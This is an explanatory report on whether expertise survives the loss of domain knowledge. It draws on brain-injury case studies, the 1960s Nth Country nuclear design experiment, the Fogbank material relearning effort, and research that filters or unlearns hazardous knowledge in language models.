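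IQ scores have a standard deviation of 15, so these were very large differences. A person with an IQ of 130 scores higher than about 98 per cent of people, but a fluid score 40 points lower, at 90, is higher than only about 25 per cent. Duncan and colleagues concluded that general intelligence may largely reflect frontal lobe function.

Tranel, Manzel and Anderson (2008), in *Is the prefrontal cortex important for fluid intelligence?*, tested that conclusion on many more people. They compared 80 patients who had prefrontal damage with 80 similar patients who had damage elsewhere in the brain. All took Matrix Reasoning, a test added to a later edition of the Wechsler scale to measure fluid ability better. It shows a pattern with a missing piece, and the person chooses the piece that completes it. The two groups' scores were indistinguishable, whichever part of the prefrontal cortex was damaged.

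The two studies are more compatible than they seem. Duncan and colleagues compared two scores from the same patients, while Tranel and colleagues compared patients with different injuries. If damage elsewhere lowers fluid ability as much as prefrontal damage does, a comparison between the groups would find no difference even though both had become worse. Tranel and colleagues also acknowledge that Matrix Reasoning may not be a valid measure of fluid ability. Their results are good evidence against a simple link between the frontal lobes and fluid ability, but people can still lose a lot of reasoning ability while their IQ scores stay high.

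### A bird expert with semantic dementia

Semantic dementia comes closest to removing a person's knowledge and leaving their reasoning intact. It damages the front of the temporal lobes and gradually destroys knowledge of what words, objects and sounds mean, while many other abilities last much longer. *Music models aberrant rule decoding and reward valuation in dementia* reports an average verbal IQ of 87 in a small group of patients, compared with 119 in healthy people. On a 32-point abstract matrix test, the patients scored 24 and the healthy people 25.

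*Avian agnosia* (Mole, Baker and colleagues, 2019) describes SA, a 61-year-old man with the disease. He had been ringing birds since he was ten, fitting them with numbered rings so that researchers could track them. He noticed that he could no longer identify birds by their calls. The study compared him with ten healthy ringers with similar experience. His score on matrix reasoning was slightly higher than their average. The table shows how well he could name things.

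| What he had to name | SA | Average of healthy ringers |
|---|---|---|
| Birds from pictures (25) | 24 | 22.6 |
| Easily confused bird species from pictures (30) | 25 | 23.2 |
| Birds from their sounds (25) | 5 | 14.1 |
| Insects from pictures (25) | 15 | 23.2 |
| Accents (9) | 0 | 7.8 |
| Famous faces (25) | 0 | 19.2 |

He could always tell whether two recordings of birds were the same, so his hearing wasn't the problem. He also had unlimited time and could replay each sound, but he couldn't recover the names despite his good abstract reasoning, because reasoning alone can't establish which bird makes which call.

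Testing a single patient requires an unusual calculation. If x is the patient's score, and M and s are the average and standard deviation of n healthy people, the team used

t = (x − M) / (s × √(1 + 1/n))

For bird sounds this gives (5 − 14.1) / (4.12 × √1.1), or −2.1. About 3 in 100 healthy ringers should score that low. The result is probably not due to chance, but a test with so few healthy people can miss any loss that isn't large.

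SA kept much more knowledge of birds than of other subjects. He could tell a marsh tit from a willow tit but couldn't identify a picture of a camel. Mole and colleagues describe two earlier patients with a similar pattern. A former car worker kept more knowledge of cars, and a former botanist more knowledge of plants, than people who weren't experts in those subjects. But a professional trumpeter with the disease, who could still read musical notation, had trouble recognizing music by ear.

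One explanation comes from a computer model trained on many more examples of either birds or fish. It learned to represent the items in the more familiar group as more distinct from one another, so those items should stay recognizable for longer when damage blurs all of the model's representations. If human memory works the same way, experts with semantic dementia lose their general knowledge before their expert knowledge, whereas an experimenter would want to remove the expert knowledge.

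SA's reasoning wasn't completely intact either. Asked what "All that glitters is not gold" means, he replied that other things glitter too, such as silver and diamonds. He may have lost the meaning of the proverb or the ability to think about it abstractly, and the answer doesn't show which.

### An artist who forgot the history of art

Amnesia can suddenly remove a wide range of facts. The illustrator Lonni Sue Johnson had drawn covers for the *New Yorker*, played the viola in amateur orchestras and flown her own planes. In 2007, at age 57, she had a viral brain infection that destroyed almost all of her hippocampus, which people need to form new memories. Gregory, McCloskey and Landau (2014), in *Profound loss of general knowledge in retrograde amnesia*, found that her vocabulary was normal and that her perceptual reasoning score, 104, was slightly above average.

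Her knowledge of art and music was nearly gone. She could name the artist of only one or two of 63 famous paintings, compared with an average of 45 for people with similar training. She couldn't name the composer of any of 61 pieces of classical music, and did no better than chance when the team gave her three composers to choose from. On a test of American history and government, her other great interest, she answered fewer than half the questions correctly, while healthy people of her age answered 91 per cent correctly. Expertise doesn't seem to have protected her knowledge the way it protected SA's.

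She could still draw, though, and Gregory and colleagues say her new work is recognizably hers. She could also play unfamiliar viola music from the page and improvise in a suitable style. Her skills involved more than trained movements, as Landau's team found that she had also kept factual knowledge about how to play music, fly and drive. When researchers asked her how to paint a watercolour, she was "articulate and full of detail", Barbara Landau told Medical Xpress (2016).

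Johnson had lost knowledge about art but kept much of the knowledge that artists use to make it, so her case isn't good evidence that experts can work without domain knowledge. Knowing that Botticelli painted *The Birth of Venus*, for example, doesn't help an artist mix a colour. A knowledge test can therefore show a very large loss in someone who has kept the skills that matter most for their work. Someone might also be able to recite the history of surgery after forgetting how to operate.

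Nobody measured whether her new drawings were as good as her old ones. She now draws more than she paints and often combines pictures with word puzzles. Commissioned work might be harder for her, since a newspaper illustrator has to know something about the news. She failed to recognize Clinton, Carter and Obama as names of presidents.

Gregory and colleagues mention a professional cellist with a similar mixture of losses. He could tell famous classical pieces from unfamiliar ones as well as other musicians could, but had trouble recalling composers' names. Gregory and colleagues point out that the first test required recognition and the second required recall. Recognition is usually easier, so the cellist may have kept no special musical knowledge.

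Such patients are rare, and researchers are more likely to write about those with striking losses. Almost nobody tests an expert's skill before an illness, so the team had to rely on Johnson's family to describe what she used to know. Gregory and colleagues warn that her losses may be unusually broad even for someone with her injuries. Her case shows that a person can lose facts about a field while keeping practical skills in it, but not how often this happens.

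Amnesia also makes it hard to find out whether a good reasoner could rebuild lost knowledge. Johnson scored 34 out of 36 when she copied a complicated drawing, but zero when she tried to draw it from memory ten minutes later. To work out a field again, a person has to remember each result long enough to use it in the next step, and her illness had taken away that ability along with the knowledge.

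## Weapons scientists who lacked or lost the knowledge

Two groups of American weapons scientists had to work without specialist knowledge but, unlike Lonni Sue Johnson, had healthy memories and years to complete the task. In the 1960s, a weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists to design a nuclear weapon without access to the laboratory's secrets. About forty years later, the government had to relearn how to make a material it had produced in the 1980s.

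### Three physicists without the secrets

In the 1950s, American analysts wondered which country would be the fourth to get nuclear weapons. After France tested one in 1960, they began to speak of the "Nth country" instead. In 1964, the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, began the Nth Country Experiment. Its stated aim, quoted in Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*, was to see whether "a few capable physicists, unfamiliar with nuclear weapons" could produce a credible design from unclassified information.

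According to the National Security Archive (2025), Livermore chose David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had recently finished doctorates in physics, for the experiment. Robert Selden, another recent PhD, joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966. The physicists could read anything in the open literature and get unclassified help with computing and other technical work, but they had to avoid all classified information. They could communicate with the committee that monitored them only in writing, because a raised eyebrow might have revealed whether they were on the right track.

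Such hints can replace a great deal of knowledge. Someone facing ten independent yes-or-no choices has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible combinations to consider. If an expert's expression shows whether each choice is right, ten glances at the expert are enough to find the correct combination.

The laboratory expected the work to take a year. The physicists had a first complete design by the end of 1965 and finished their final report in December 1966, after about three person-years of effort. They chose a harder type of weapon than necessary, partly because the problem appealed to them more. Two Livermore reviewers remarked that a real government might care more about quick results. Three person-years is therefore a poor estimate of the minimum effort required.

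### Whether the design would have worked

The 1967 "test" of the design was hypothetical, since nobody built anything. Decades later, Dobson recalled that James Frank, the veteran weapons designer who edited the laboratory's report, had told the physicists that their weapon would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima.

The historian Alex Wellerstein doubts that this is good evidence of success. In *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)* (Wellerstein, 2012), he points out that Frank's phrase is vague and that censors removed most of the technical evaluation. The fragments they left are mostly critical. The reviewers, using computer programs the physicists didn't have, calculated different values for two of the physicists' numbers. They also thought the physicists were too confident in their prediction of the weapon's power. Wellerstein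 suspects the weapon would have been quite weak, if it worked at all.

Wellerstein also argued that nothing in the report implied that anyone except the physicists expected the design to work. Documents later released by the National Security Archive weaken this argument. Frank introduced briefings on the experiment by noting that two facts about it were unclassified: the physicists had used only unclassified sources, and they had succeeded. A State Department announcement also called the design workable. The laboratory evidently considered the experiment a success, but by that it may have meant only that experts found the design credible.

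*Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (Dennis, 2013) describes how the first designers at Livermore, which opened in 1952, had access to all the written knowledge of Los Alamos, the older weapons laboratory, but their first two tests failed. Their unusual designs made failure more likely, but they were professionals with classified information and must have thought the designs had a good chance of working. Three physicists with less information could easily have made a similar mistake, and no test would have exposed it.

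The three physicists recognized part of this limit themselves. They thought their design was credible without a test, but they saw no way to design a credible thermonuclear weapon, a more advanced type, without testing it.

### What the physicists still had

During the briefings, someone asked whether any three physicists could have done the same, and Frank suggested that they couldn't. Livermore selected its physicists strictly and its postdoctoral researchers even more strictly, and looked for people who had shown they could do independent research. He put the three in the top quarter of Americans with physics doctorates.

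The selection didn't separate general reasoning from stored knowledge, so Frank's answer can't show that reasoning mattered more. A physicist in the top quarter probably reasons better than the average physicist and also knows more physics. Nobody gave the problem to equally clever people from another field, such as lawyers, for comparison. The experiment is closer to the studies of experts outside their specialty than to a test of general reasoning, although these outsiders had years to work on the problem and Schraagen's psychologists spent 13 minutes on theirs.

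The physicists could also use a large scientific literature, much of it published after 1945, from which the laboratory withheld only classified material. Dobson and Selden later mentioned unclassified reports in Livermore's library among their sources. Other people had already made many of the measurements the physicists needed, so they could look up facts that they could not have worked out by reasoning alone.

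Dobson and his colleagues also knew a solution existed. The scientists at Los Alamos during the Second World War had more people, more experience and some of the world's best physicists, but they weren't sure an atomic bomb was possible. When an approach failed, they had to consider that the whole project might fail. Dobson's group could assume the fault lay in the approach and try another, much as someone solving a chess puzzle keeps looking because they know there is a win.

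The physicists may also have learned some secrets. The laboratory's report includes an appendix on what they already knew about nuclear weapons and on possible security leaks, both at Livermore and in the open literature. Censors removed the details, so outsiders can't tell how much the physicists worked out themselves and how much they picked up. An AI developer has the same problem when a filter misses some documents in the training data.

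Even a perfect design would have left most of the work undone. The report's cost estimate assumed that the Nth country would have factories and laboratories for making weapons. The facilities for producing the nuclear material alone would have cost about $60 million and employed several hundred people. Frank thought that even stolen official blueprints would convey only some basic facts, and that understanding was much harder to transfer.

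### A material the United States had to make again

Fogbank is the code name of a material in some American nuclear warheads. The government keeps its composition and purpose secret. After production ended, the government closed the plant and dismantled everything except a small pilot plant. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for the warheads, began a programme to refurbish one ageing type, the W76, and needed more Fogbank.

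The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the agency no longer knew how to make it. According to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), the agency had kept few records of the process in the 1980s, and almost all the staff who understood it had retired or left.

The agency knew about the problem from the start and listed Fogbank among the programme's greatest risks. It planned to open a new plant two years before full production so that staff could relearn the process. Meanwhile, they would practise in the pilot plant, and the agency would consider developing a substitute. But the new plant opened about a year late, after an unrealistic construction schedule and a dispute over safety rules. Work in the pilot plant stopped after 2003 because the agency had moved the money to other programmes. When the agency paid for more work there in 2004,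 staff learned that certain techniques greatly affected the material's quality, but they did less work than originally planned.

The agency soon dropped the substitute. It was confident it could make Fogbank because it had done so before, even though it had warned in its own review of an earlier warhead programme that this assumption was often wrong. It also dropped the substitute because the Navy preferred a material that had worked in nuclear tests, and because the computer simulations of the time couldn't show that a substitute would behave in exactly the same way.

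In March 2007, the agency discovered problems with its final batches of Fogbank. It made the material a priority for all its laboratories and plants, but still missed its September deadline. It produced the first refurbished warhead in September 2008, a year late and after an overrun of $69 million. That sum had three parts:

$22 million + $23 million + $24 million = $69 million

The agency spent the first amount on solving the production problems, the second on reviving work on a substitute, and the third on keeping an assembly plant ready while it waited. Less than a third of the overrun therefore went directly to fixing Fogbank production. But the overrun excludes whatever the agency had already planned to spend on relearning the process.

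GAO blamed the delay mainly on management, and noted that the plant's late opening matched the programme's delay almost exactly. But the late opening mattered so much because the staff needed two years in the plant to relearn their work. If the agency had kept its expertise, it might have managed with less preparation. Poor management and missing knowledge each added to the delay and expense caused by the other, so the year and the $69 million can't be attributed to lost knowledge alone.

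### The impurity nobody had written down

The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* cites a 2009 Los Alamos journal article, *Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained*, which reports that staff reconstructed the production process from historical records because most of the people who had run it were no longer available. According to the article, the original process had left a particular impurity in the material, and a later stage of production depended on its effects. Nobody had recorded this, tested for it or controlled it. The new plant's purification process removed more of the impurity, which made the final product worse. Once investigators found the cause, staff could control the amount of the impurity.

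The original staff apparently didn't know that the impurity mattered, so the crucial fact wasn't even tacit knowledge, and the old plant had worked partly by luck. A retired technician might still have saved the new team a lot of time by insisting on the old purification method, without being able to explain why it was better. Experienced staff can preserve a process they don't fully understand by not changing it.

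Unrecorded details can add up quickly. Suppose that a written procedure leaves out ten conditions that matter, and that competent staff following normal good practice get each one right nine times out of ten. If the conditions are independent, the chance of getting all ten right is

0.9¹⁰ = 0.35

The product fails about two times in three, and the failure doesn't show which condition was wrong. Normal good practice also misled the Fogbank staff, because it favours purer materials.

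The agency insisted that it "did not lose the recipe for Fogbank or forget how to produce it", in questions and answers reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009). It explained that it had closed the old plant and had to build a new production line from nothing, and that this is always difficult with a complex material. It admitted that the departure of experienced staff had made the work harder, but described the new Fogbank as at least as good as the old.

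The agency had an obvious interest in reassuring the public about its weapons, but its denial and GAO's criticism are partly compatible. Staff may well have had the recipe, since they reconstructed the process from records, but the recipe was incomplete. If knowing how to make something means being able to make it, the agency didn't know how until about 2008. By then, its staff understood the material better than the people who had first produced it.

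Other groups also had reasons to make the loss look large or small. According to Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile*, supporters of new warhead designs had cited Fogbank as evidence that the government couldn't maintain the old warheads indefinitely. Nuclear Watch, which favours disarmament, argues that the agency only had to give the problem some emphasis to solve it. That seems too dismissive, since the agency had named Fogbank as a major risk in 2000 and still failed to make usable material seven years later.

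### Could nuclear weapons be uninvented?

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued that nuclear weapons could be uninvented in an "important (though qualified) sense". People often argue the opposite, and conclude that disarmament can't last. Physics textbooks would survive disarmament, but designing and building weapons also takes tacit knowledge, which newcomers learn by working with experienced people. If designers stopped work and trained no successors, this knowledge would die with them, and anyone who wanted the weapons later would have to go through something like the original invention again. MacKenzie and Spinardi expected a ban on nuclear tests to cause some of the same loss even without disarmament.

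Much of the evidence comes from scientists who underestimated the task of building an atomic bomb. *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper version of the argument, describes how the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff. Soviet scientists set out to copy the American bomb from a detailed description supplied by the spy Klaus Fuchs, but took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Britain also took longer than the Americans, although some of its scientists had worked on the original bomb.

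These delays are weaker evidence than they look. The Soviet Union had to create a nuclear industry in a country that war had devastated, as the two sociologists acknowledge. If a country designs its weapon and builds its factories at the same time, the project takes as long as the slower of the two tasks:

total time = max(design time, factory time)

If the factories take four years, a country will finish after four years whether its designers need one year or three. Fuchs's description could therefore have saved the Soviet designers years of work without making the first test any earlier. The same problem affects an example Dennis takes from news reports, in which Pakistan received Chinese blueprints for a bomb but apparently didn't develop its own much faster.

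Interviews with American designers provide more direct evidence. The designers emphatically told MacKenzie and Spinardi that human judgement was still necessary, even though their computer programs ran to as many as a million lines. The United States had at most a few dozen fully experienced designers. Dennis puts the number at 50 even at the height of the Cold War, and reports that the laboratories need about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a good weapons designer. Designers have an interest in presenting themselves as irreplaceable, but ten years of training on top of a doctorate suggests there is a lot to learn.

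Dennis accepts that tacit knowledge matters but thinks that lacking it only slows a country down. He calls tacit knowledge a "show slower" rather than a show stopper. Without it, a weapons programme fails more often at first, costs more and takes longer, but a determined country with enough money can recreate the knowledge. He and the two sociologists disagree less than their language suggests, since MacKenzie and Spinardi also thought that reinvention was possible and allowed that people who took short cuts might put together a crude weapon reasonably quickly.

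Dennis also points out that the amount of tacit knowledge a task requires can fall over time. When biologists first used the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA, each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work. Manufacturers later built much of that skill into machines that any trained person can use. If the tools for a lost technology improved in a similar way, people returning to it after fifty years might need less skill than its inventors did. In a small example of this, the simulations that couldn't validate a substitute for Fogbank in 2000 had improved enough by 2007 for the agency to try again.

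*Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) treats the loss of tacit knowledge as one part of "unmaking" a whole system of materials, skills and institutions. This is a more realistic account of how a capability disappears, but it makes the effect of lost knowledge harder to isolate, because a country that had dismantled its weapons complex would also lack factories, suppliers and political support.

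Fogbank is a mild test of the uninvention argument. The agency lost the expertise for one material but still had some records, a pilot plant, several national laboratories and old warheads containing the original product. With these, it recovered the knowledge in under a decade. That fits Dennis's view, but it can't show how long recovery would take in a country that had kept only the textbooks.

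### Designing and making

The Nth Country physicists seem to have recovered more of the knowledge they lacked than the Fogbank staff managed for years, and with far fewer people. Part of the reason is that they could derive more of what they needed. They knew the laws of physics, could look up many measurements and had computers to work out the consequences. The Fogbank staff could hardly have deduced from general chemistry that their product needed a particular impurity, so they had to make the material, see it fail and investigate.

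The contrast isn't complete, because a design also depends on facts that reasoning alone can't supply. The Livermore reviewers noted that the physicists had little firm information about one property of their design, and that their predictions were extremely sensitive to it. Wellerstein explains that American and Soviet designers trusted their calculations only because thousands of test explosions had let them correct their equations. The three physicists could make a prediction from published physics but couldn't find out how wrong it was.

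The two groups also had to meet very different standards. The Fogbank staff had to make material good enough to go into a warhead, while the physicists had to write a report that experienced designers found credible. The Fogbank staff might have met the physicists' standard years earlier, since they had reconstructed a plausible process from the old records and a reviewer would have had no reason to ask about an impurity.

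## Language models trained or altered to lack expert knowledge

Researchers can train two language models in the same way, except that they leave one subject out of the second model's training data, and then give both the same test. They can also remove knowledge from a trained model and compare it with the original. Nobody could make either comparison with the physicists at Livermore.

### Filtering the training data

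O'Brien and colleagues trained each of their models from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). For each filtered model, they repeated some of the remaining documents to replace those the filter had removed, so the filtering removed one subject without reducing the total amount of training. They then tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of dual-use biology on which guessing among the four options scores 25 per cent. The unfiltered model had enough training to score about 50 per cent.

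In closed-book tests, the filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one on this kind of biology, but the team found no loss in unrelated abilities. When the team put the missing information in the prompt, as in an open-book test, the filtered models could still read and apply it.

Open-book access won't always restore so much. The good readers in Recht and Leslie's study also had the text, and it didn't make up for not knowing baseball. A text helps less when readers have to fill in a great deal, as they would with a laboratory's notes on a failed experiment, than when it contains the answer.

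The experiment also can't show how much a strong reasoner could have worked out. The models had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by 2026 standards, and the team skipped the training that teaches a model to follow instructions because it needed only single answers. The models therefore had little chance to rederive anything, so their scores measure only the initial drop in performance. A model can also sometimes pick the right multiple-choice option from its wording, which could be mistaken for rederivation, so O'Brien and colleagues also used a set of questions without such shortcuts.

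Moonshot, a Chinese company, tried something similar with a far more capable model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), the company removed cyberattack material from the model's training, which lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. The previous model had scored 33 per cent.

Only the drop of 9.5 points compares the same model with and without the material. It doubled the share of the test that the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent. The comparison with the previous model is much looser, because the two differ in many other ways. Even so, the new model kept most of its lead over the old one:

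(81 − 33) / (90.5 − 33) = 83%

Reasoning may have replaced some of the missing knowledge. Much of hacking can be deduced from how programs and networks work, and no company would remove that knowledge from a model it sells for writing software. A model that can run code can also test its guesses. But the filter may have missed a lot of relevant text, and the scores alone don't show whether a model rederived an attack or had read about it.

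### Moving knowledge into removable parts

Filtering requires a developer to train a model from the beginning. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, found a way to separate hazardous knowledge from the rest of a finished model. They used mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many separate blocks and a router sends each token through only a few of them. Two of the three models have 256 blocks per layer, and the router picks eight.

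The team added eight new blocks to every layer, each copied from an existing block that the model used more for text on the hazardous subject than for ordinary text. They then trained the model further on both kinds of text. Hazardous text could change only the new blocks and the router, while ordinary text trained the old blocks with the new ones switched off. The old blocks were no longer trained on hazardous text, and their knowledge of the subject faded. The team then removed the new blocks. Finally, they altered some of the remaining parts so that hazardous text would produce a meaningless pattern of activity inside the model.

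The table shows the results for biology, in per cent. MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems.

| Model | WMDP-Bio before | WMDP-Bio after | MMLU before | MMLU after | GSM8K before | GSM8K after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 83.2 | 32.4 | 82.4 | 77.2 | 85.8 | 83.3 |
| Intern-S2 | 83.4 | 29.6 | 85.0 | 81.0 | 87.1 | 83.8 |
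| Gemma 4 | 78.9 | 33.6 | 74.3 | 68.7 | 71.4 | 66.0 |

Since guessing scores 25 per cent, the share of the original advantage over guessing that Qwen3.5 lost is

(83.2 − 32.4) / (83.2 − 25) = 87%

The new blocks held much of the knowledge. Putting them back into the cleaned Qwen3.5 raised its score from 32.4 to 80.8 per cent. In Intern-S2, cutting out the new blocks lowered the biology score by 15 points, while cutting out the same number of randomly chosen old blocks hardly changed it. But with the new blocks cut out, the three models still scored between 63 and 70 per cent before the clean-up, so a good deal of the knowledge remained elsewhere.

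The models also lost knowledge of neighbouring subjects. Ten biology and health subjects make up 15 per cent of the MMLU questions, but they accounted for 57 to 75 per cent of the models' losses on that test. After the removal, Intern-S2 scored 68.2 per cent on these ten subjects and 83.2 per cent on all the others. A medical student would find this model noticeably worse, but a developer might welcome the loss, because a model could use ordinary biology to rederive some of the removed knowledge. Shumailov and colleagues illustrate the same difficulty with a toy example about a tiger and a zebra.

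Jin and colleagues also tried the clean-up alone on the original Intern-S2. Its WMDP-Bio score fell almost as far, to 33.3 per cent, but the model still scored 85.8 per cent on the neighbouring subjects. It knew ordinary biology well but could not answer the specialist questions. This may not show that specialist knowledge is hard to derive from general biology, because the clean-up scrambles the model's activity whenever the specialist subject comes up, which probably prevents the model from reasoning about the subject as well as from remembering it.

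The team repeated the whole procedure, this time targeting knowledge of cyberattacks. Two of the models lost about three points on the mathematics problems, but Gemma 4 fell from 71.4 to 53.6 per cent. Gemma 4 regained most of the lost points after ordinary further training, which suggests that the procedure had disrupted its mathematical ability rather than removed something mathematics depends on.

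Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue in *Position* that an unlearned model should be judged against one retrained without the unwanted data. The retrained model might still answer some questions correctly by using what it learned elsewhere, so perfect removal would not necessarily reduce a model to guessing. A model that refuses every question can therefore score lower than one that never had the knowledge. Yoon and colleagues classify WMDP as a test of whether developers have suppressed an ability, not of whether they have removed the influence of particular data. By their standard, O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models are the right comparison, and Jin and colleagues had no such model to compare with theirs.

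Some of the removed biology also returned when Jin and colleagues trained their models further, though less than with other unlearning methods.

### Whether knowledge and reasoning have separate places

If a network stored facts and reasoning separately, a developer could remove one without affecting the other. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo and colleagues (2025) tried to separate them without targeting a particular subject area. They examined curvature, which measures how sharply a model's errors grow when its parameters change in a particular direction.

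A memorized passage depends on a few specific settings, so changing them ruins that passage and affects little else. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 100 for one passage and zero for 999 others, an average of 0.1, while another direction has a curvature of 2 for all 1,000. Removing the directions with the lowest average curvature should therefore destroy memorized passages first and leave widely used abilities in place.

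After this edit, the models recited much less of their training text. They also became worse at answering factual questions from memory, but could still answer them from a supplied text and still did well on logical reasoning. This resembles the result of filtering, although nobody had specified which facts to remove.

The models also became worse at arithmetic, which most people would count as reasoning. A model that does a sum in one step may rely on specialized mechanisms, much as a person relies on multiplication tables. The edit apparently separates specialized abilities from widely shared ones, which differs from separating knowledge from reasoning. An engineer, for example, reasons with a specialized sense of which loads matter in a structure.

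A language model processes each token through a series of layers, starting with the lowest. In *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, Yang, Gao and Wu (2025) had 15 models answer questions immediately and then again after reasoning step by step. Activity in the lower layers was similar in both cases, while activity in the higher layers differed more. Yang and colleagues concluded that knowledge is mainly in the lower layers and reasoning in the higher ones.

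The evidence does not fully support the conclusion. The models had different instructions in the two conditions and produced different text, so one would expect the higher layers, which are closest to the output, to differ anyway.

In *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models on 24 benchmarks and examined some of the models internally. The lower layers of one model at first seemed to respond quite differently to different benchmarks, but much of this difference disappeared when the team added the same ending to every question. Even before this change, the difference did not reliably distinguish knowledge tasks from reasoning tasks.

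In another test, which did find a contrast, the team used a simple statistical classifier to try to predict the correct option from a model's internal activity before it had written anything. For one model, the classifier beat a constant guess by 69 percentage points on school science questions and 22 on biomedical ones, but by only 18 on logic and 11 on mathematics. This pattern is consistent with the model recalling facts as it reads a question but working out the answers to mathematics problems as it writes. The team describes these findings as associations, not as evidence of what causes the answers.

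A language model may not store even a single fact in one place. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (Elhelo, Globerson and Geva, 2026) tested simple facts, such as that Paris is the capital of France, in several formats, including open questions, fill-in-the-blank sentences, four-option multiple choice and true-or-false statements. If each fact were in a single store, a model that learned it for one format should soon be able to use it in any other format it had mastered. A 7-billion-parameter model failed to do this in 48 per cent of the testable cases.

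The team then searched for small groups of components that a model needed to state one fact in one format. For facts about countries' official languages, disabling such a group reduced accuracy in its own format by 29 to 89 per cent, but reduced accuracy on the same fact in other formats by no more than 8 per cent. A developer could therefore stop a model from answering a multiple-choice question about a fact correctly while the model could still state that fact in an essay.

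Step-by-step reasoning recovered much of the loss. Disabling components for facts about which country a landmark is in reduced accuracy by 20 to 72 per cent when the model answered directly, but by only 12 to 30 per cent when it reasoned first. The model could not have deduced the country of a landmark it knew nothing about, so it had apparently recalled the fact through components it normally uses for other formats. Disabling those components instead reduced accuracy much more for step-by-step answers than for direct ones.

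This is a serious problem for testing rederivation in an altered model, because a correct answer after a long chain of reasoning can look derived even if the reasoning only helped the model remember it. Elhelo and colleagues studied well-known facts, but specialist knowledge may have fewer alternative routes to recall. Contingent questions are still a useful check for knowledge that survived the removal.

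### Unlearning that damages reasoning

Removing a model's knowledge of one subject sometimes also worsens its reasoning about unrelated ones. Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model Unlearning*, removed knowledge of hazardous biology from models that write out their reasoning before answering. They used a common method that, like Jin and colleagues' clean-up, scrambles a model's internal activity on the unwanted text. They then tested a 14-billion-parameter model on competition and other difficult mathematics and on graduate-level science.

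| Version of the model | WMDP score | Average on the three reasoning tests |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 75.7% | 65.7% |
| Common method | 30.6% | 48.9% |
| Method with protection for reasoning | 30.7% | 63.0% |

A different unlearning method reduced the model to zero on all three reasoning tests. In the version shown in the last row, the team kept the model's internal activity on worked mathematics problems close to its original pattern during unlearning. That version lost just as much on the WMDP test but very little on reasoning, which is strong evidence that the model did not need the hazardous biology for mathematics. The common method had damaged the model's reasoning by accident, so the reasoning losses do little to support the hypothesis that reasoning depends on stored knowledge.

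The three tests are weak evidence about reasoning within biology, the subject the team removed, because none of them concentrates on it. A model could keep all its mathematical ability and still be unable to judge which explanation of a failed biology experiment is plausible.

The team also read what the models wrote before answering. They counted a reasoning text as revealing if it supported the right answer, added relevant information or correctly ruled out a wrong option. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the common method reduced the share of revealing texts from 72.5 to 19.7 per cent. Only some of what these texts revealed must come from memory. A model might rederive a little of it, for example by ruling out an option that contradicts ordinary biology. Whether the model recalled or rederived the information hardly matters to a developer who wants the ability gone, but it is the main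 question for explaining expertise.

*Towards Reasoning-Preserving Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025) found a similar conflict in models that also process images. Existing methods either left information the model was supposed to forget in its reasoning or badly damaged the reasoning. In one illustration, the model should forget that a person lives in Japan, but its reasoning mentions that he lives in Tokyo. A developer who removes one fact must also find the other facts that imply it, and in a field like medicine there may be very many.

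Some researchers hope that removing facts will improve reasoning by freeing capacity for it. In *Digital Metabolism*, Peng, Fang and Sun (2026) took a model with half a billion parameters and removed 15 facts about which country a city is in. The model's recall of them fell from 100 per cent to zero, but it still answered every question correctly when the prompt contained the fact. Training had rewarded the model for this combination, so the result is less impressive than it would be in a model that had only lost the facts. The altered model also began to write out more steps in mathematics problems. The team calls this evidence only suggestive, and it can hardly be more with 15 facts and one very small model.

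### How models differ from people

These experiments come closer to removing an expert's knowledge than anything researchers can do with people, but language models are imperfect substitutes for human experts. A model trained on filtered data never had the knowledge, so it resembles an able novice more than an engineer who has forgotten structural engineering. A model altered to remove the knowledge may keep habits it learned with it, so results from one kind of model may not apply to the other.

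Models can make up for missing knowledge in ways that people can't. A person needs years to learn a specialty from textbooks, while a model can read a long document in seconds and use it immediately. A model can also work on a problem for days without tiring, and a developer can run many copies at once. The game programs showed that search can greatly improve performance when a player has the complete rules, but it helps much less when there is no way to tell which line of thought is right.

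Breadth may matter even more, because a large model that lacks virology may still have about as much knowledge of biochemistry, immunology, statistics and veterinary medicine as a good graduate in each. Experts outside their specialty can fall back on the rest of their own field, but no person has so many neighbouring fields to reason from. Human experts' performance outside their specialty may therefore be too low an estimate of what a model could rederive, unless the developer has also removed the neighbouring fields.

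Yang and colleagues provide some evidence about how far reasoning can go without the necessary facts. They measured what each model gained by reasoning before it answered:

gain = answers corrected − answers spoiled

Reasoning changed 10.2 per cent of one 14-billion-parameter model's answers from wrong to right, for example, and 4.2 per cent from right to wrong, a gain of 6.0 points. Averaged over the 15 models, the gain was 19.0 points in mathematics, 11.5 in physics, 8.6 in chemistry and 0.5 in biology and medicine. In political science, reasoning lowered the score by 3.0 points. The researchers conclude that reasoning can't compensate for a gap in knowledge.

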